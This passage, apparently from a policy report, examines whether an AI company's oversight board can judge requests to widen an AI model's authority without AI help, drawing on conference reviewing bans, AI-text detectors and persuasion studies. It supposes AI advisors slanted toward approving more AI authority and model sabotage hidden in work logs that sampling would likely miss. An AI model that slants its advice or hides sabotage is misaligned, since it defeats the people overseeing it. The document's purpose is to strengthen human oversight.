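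| A warning halves the harm that a slanted advisor does | 55% | Never | 59% |
| Half of all requests are unsafe | 27% | 30% | 28% |

The second row may be the most useful to a board that distrusts AI. If the board gives its unassisted reviewers more time and better staff, and their errors fall by half, excluding AI becomes worthwhile even when the risk of slant is much lower. The third row favors AI slightly, because it is calculated as if the warning had no effect on how well people use sound advice.

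Nobody has measured any of these inputs for requests to give AI more authority. The experiment proposed earlier, which compares unassisted reviewers with reviewers using an AI instructed to favour approval, could supply the error rates. Asking directors whether AI helps them would be much less reliable. AI Frontiers mentions a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers using AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster.

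The board has to judge for itself how much worse one error is than the other, because the answer depends partly on how much harm the company is willing to risk. The share of unsafe requests is harder to estimate because some past approvals may have been mistakes that nobody noticed.

The chance of a slant, *q*, is probably the hardest figure to estimate, and it isn't really separate from how much harm the slant does. All eleven models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested leaned towards AI on salaries and degrees. If that lean carries over to advice about authority, *q* could be close to 100%, and a board that kept the other figures would conclude it should exclude AI. But the 60% figure describes an advisor slanted badly enough to get most unsafe requests approved, and a lean that every model shares might be much milder. If every advisor leaned towards AI, but only enough to raise wrong approvals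 from 5% to 12%, the assisted panel would still approve fewer unsafe requests than the unassisted one.

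## Can a review be kept free of AI when AI is everywhere?

Comparing AI-assisted and unassisted reviewers makes sense only if the unassisted ones really work without AI. The closest thing to a large test of this is the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where over 17,000 people reviewed more than 24,000 research papers. The organisers told most reviewers not to use AI.

### A ban among willing reviewers

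ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative one banned them from every stage of reviewing, apart from accidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. Programme chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that they offered both because past reviewers were split. In a small survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to have AI.

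Authors could insist on AI-free review, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. In return, they had to be willing to review other people's papers without AI. Reviewers also stated a preference, and half of them accepted either the AI ban or the permissive policy. The organisers then matched papers with reviewers and gave each reviewer one policy for everything they reviewed. Everyone under the ban had asked for it or said they didn't mind, so a company would struggle to find a more willing group.

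*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers using AI despite a ban, in 795 reviews. Authors who submit a paper to ICML have to supply a reviewer from among themselves, and the organisers rejected the paper if that reviewer had broken the ban, which led to 497 rejections.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. They were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews that were supposed to be AI-free. This is a lower bound, because the organisers wanted to be nearly certain of every accusation, and they say their test may have caught only the most careless uses.

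Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, looked for AI use that the organisers had missed. They surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those the organisers had caught, and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Sign of AI use | Reviewers under the ban | Reviewers under the permissive policy |
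|---|---|---|
| The organisers' test flagged the review | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| The reviewer admitted using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram did not class the review as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The middle column shows how much the organisers' test missed. Depending on the measure, the ban reduced AI use by half, by three-quarters or by a fifth. The one-fifth figure is the fairest comparison, because it covers only reviewers who accepted either policy and whom the organisers then assigned at random. In the other two rows, people who disliked AI were more likely to be under the ban, so the ban looks more effective than it was. Pangram makes mistakes, and it can't detect a reviewer who asks a model to explain the paper and then writes every word of the review. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is probably well above the 22.5% who admitted using AI.

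Reviewers were more likely to break the permissive policy's limits than the ban. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for feedback to include or having it identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. They often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were forbidden. This is a problem for an oversight board, because "use AI for the evidence but not for your judgment" is probably the most sensible rule it could adopt, and people broke this kind of rule most often.

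The choice of policy made almost no difference to the acceptance rate. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, the conference accepted 27.0% of those it randomly moved to AI-free review and 26.5% of the others. AI-free review could still be useful, because many reviewers broke the ban, even the permissive policy forbade letting AI judge the papers, and similar acceptance rates can result from different decisions about individual papers. But the result suggests that a ban many reviewers break does little harm and gives little protection.

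### How much of the reviewing AI does elsewhere

The best-known estimate of AI-written reviews covers ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classed 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so AI use alone did not break its rules.

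Emi's company sells the detector, and another detector gives very different results. On a sample of about 600 papers, *Sem-Detect* (2026) classed 5% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while Pangram's program classed 24% that way. Most of the disagreement was about text that a person might have written and an AI polished. ICLR (2026) called such detectors' accuracy "far from perfect" in its retrospective. It used two of them, but only to show the people supervising the reviews which reviews to look at. A board likewise couldn't discipline a director because a detector flagged the director's writing. It would do better to control the conditions in which directors work.

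Federal judges are presumably less keen on AI than machine-learning researchers, but more than 60% of those who answered a survey had used it in their judicial work. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that the survey went to a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. Only 22.4% used AI weekly or daily, and about a fifth formally prohibited it in their chambers. The judges reported more AI use for legal research among their staff (39.8%) than by themselves (30%). A director who doesn't use AI may therefore still get memos that an assistant researched with it.

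Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025) reports surveys in which the share of American state legislative staff using generative AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, though the first survey had only 79 replies. The newsletter *A State of the Art Welcome* quotes Will Clark, of the organisation that ran the surveys, who thinks the true figure is higher because they count only people "willing to admit" using AI. In a case very close to the board's, a state legislator told a committee meeting about AI that AI had helped write some of his remarks (Kansas News Service, 2026).

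Workplace rules alone don't seem to stop people from using AI. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI against their organisation's policy, and over half had hidden their use.

### Shutting out advice for a few days

A board is much easier to supervise than thousands of people reviewing papers at home. Courts sometimes sequester jurors, keeping them together, usually in a hotel, and controlling what they read and whom they talk to. Cardinals electing a pope give up their phones and have no contact with the outside world until they have chosen. In May 2025, that took 133 cardinals two days. Seven directors could spend two or three days in a room with a paper file and no devices, and nobody would need a detector to know whether they had used AI.

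A board that works without AI gets less information. Suppose a director asks on the second day whether the company's monitors were running during a suspicious training run. An AI could search the logs in minutes, while a person might need a week. Directors could send written questions to the secretary, as jurors send notes to a judge, and people could answer from the records. The secretary should also list the questions that nobody answered in time. If the list is short and the questions are trivial, the board has lost little by its isolation. If a director's vote depends on the answer to one of them, the board should postpone the vote.

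Cardinals reduce this problem by holding daily meetings before the conclave begins. A board could similarly take evidence for a month, with AI's help if its rule allows that, and isolate itself only for the final discussion and vote. Isolation would keep out last-minute advice, but not what directors had heard from AI during the month.

Long isolation is hard on people. Judges rarely sequester juries, though the jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent about eight and a half months sequestered in 1995. Isolating reviewers could work for a single decision, but not for a board that has to oversee a model all year.

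### Evidence that AI produced

Even if the directors work without AI, AI may have helped produce the file they review. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research led by its own Claude models. Anthropic put that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

Suppose the research division cites a similar index to show that its model already does much of this work without trouble. Even if the directors met in a room without devices, they would be relying on a model's rating of its own work, so their vote would be AI-free only in a very narrow sense. The rating may still be accurate, and the company may have had no other practical way to rate so many tasks.

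People can check a figure like this fairly cheaply. If staff rate a random sample of 200 tasks without AI, and the true share is 26%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26\times 0.74}{200}}\approx 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points. At twenty minutes a task, the check takes about 67 hours. Staff can also compare their rating of each task with the model's, which would reveal whether the model tends to err in one direction.

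Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. A million lines of work logs, at ten words a line, would take one person about 670 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A random 2% would take about 13 hours. If 100 of the lines contain signs of sabotage, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

but if only one line does, the chance is 2%. People working without AI can therefore catch a summary that often misdescribes the logs. To find a single act of sabotage, they would need to know where to look, or use a program that can read everything.

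The board also needs to know which parts of its file AI produced, but there may be no record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a congressional staffer pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of the US defence bill. The staffer had also copied the time stamp and the words "Claude responded", without which the answer might have passed for the staffer's own work.

Peer review has the same problem. Emi estimated that more than half the text was AI-generated in 9% of the papers submitted to ICLR, so a reviewer who scrupulously avoided AI could still have been reading its work. (Kim and colleagues used AI tools to help sort the written answers in their own survey, though they checked the results. Even the evidence on AI-free review is not quite AI-free.)

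A rule about evidence should therefore require each item to be labelled to show whether a person or an AI wrote, ran, graded and summarised the test. The directors can then decide which items people should check by hand. This relies on the research division to label its work honestly, so somebody outside it should trace a few items back to their source.

### Views formed before the review

Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The directors of an AI company very likely use them more. The company could ask its unassisted panel to give up AI for a while before the review, but whether that would help depends on how long AI's influence lasts.

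Much of the effect of a single conversation seems to fade. About 15% of it remained after five to ten months in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert persuaders, and roughly 40% remained after one month in the earlier study of almost 77,000 people. If the effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size each month, only about 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵), so the fading probably slows down. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different conversations and issues.

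Some of AI's effects on people's beliefs last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), had over 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. The change may have lasted because the AI answered each person's own reasons with specific facts. A director who has spent months asking a model detailed questions about AI safety may have been influenced in a similar way.

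These experiments measured the effect of one or a few conversations, but a director may have one every day. As an illustration, suppose a director has one persuasive conversation a month, always in the same direction, and 40% of the effect survives each month. The total effect just after each conversation would approach 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times the effect of a single conversation. Later conversations may add less than the first, and nobody has measured the effect of years of daily use.

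A month without AI would therefore probably weaken the influence of recent conversations, but it wouldn't return anyone to the views they would have had without AI. It would also make directors less familiar with what current models can do. Some of what people learn from using AI is true. An engineer who has watched an agent delete the wrong files has a good reason for caution, and the board should want the engineer to remember it. Choosing panel members with different experiences of AI seems more practical than asking everyone to give it up.

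### Losing the skill to judge without AI

An unassisted panel is useful only if its members can still do the work. The best-known evidence that AI may erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel.

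The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI after introducing it, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

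This was an observational study, and critics have proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Patients examined without AI after it was introduced may also have differed from the earlier patients in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. It would also be surprising if doctors with that much experience lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months through lack of practice. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention once they were used to AI's help.

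The study is a reason for concern, but it needs to be replicated, and spotting growths on a screen is very different from judging whether a safety argument holds up. Still, a board that plans to rely on unassisted reviewers for years can't assume they will stay good at reviewing without AI if they don't practice.

Real requests are too rare to provide that practice, but the reviewers could work on the same past requests and planted faults that the board uses to test AI advisors. If the company kept a pool of nine reviewers, and each spent two working days a month judging one such case without AI, this would take 216 working days a year, or roughly one full-time job.

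It would still be hard to tell whether their skill was slipping. The pool would produce 108 verdicts a year, and detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 20% to 30% would again take about 290 verdicts on bad requests before the change and 290 after. Even if every practice case were a bad request, the company would need over five years to collect that many verdicts. Several companies could shorten the wait by sharing practice cases and pooling their results.

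The reviewers would also need enough time for real cases, since overwork was one of the main reasons ICML's reviewers gave for turning to AI. They should spend some days testing the newest models to learn what those models can do, and other days practising their judgment without them. Finding replacements may become the hardest part. Today's reviewers mostly learned to read code and weigh evidence before AI could do it for them, but a recruit in ten years may never have done either alone, and the company would have to teach both from the beginning.

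### What "AI-free" can still mean

An AI-free review can mean any of the following, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

1. **An AI-free vote.** Directors vote in a room without devices, and no AI recommends a verdict at that meeting. Any board can do this in an afternoon. It gives little protection, because directors may arrive with their minds made up by AI advice.
2. **An AI-free discussion.** The directors isolate themselves for two or three days before they vote. This is practical for a small group, provided that the board will postpone the vote if an important question goes unanswered.
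3. **AI-free first judgments.** The board follows a commit-first rule. This is reliable if the directors write down their verdicts together under supervision. If they do it at home, ICML's experience suggests that at least a fifth may use AI anyway.
4. **An AI-free question and options.** People word the question and draft the alternatives. These documents are only a few pages long, so two or three staff could write them on computers without AI. The research division's request will probably still be partly AI-written.
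5. **AI-free forecasts and checks.** Unassisted reviewers make their own forecasts, and people recheck a random sample of the evidence. A large company can afford this if it keeps the reviewers in practice. They will often miss a danger that appears only once in the logs.
6. **AI-free evidence.** People design, run and grade every test and read all the logs. This is possible for a simple agent with a narrow job. For a frontier model that wants permission to run research, it is close to impossible.
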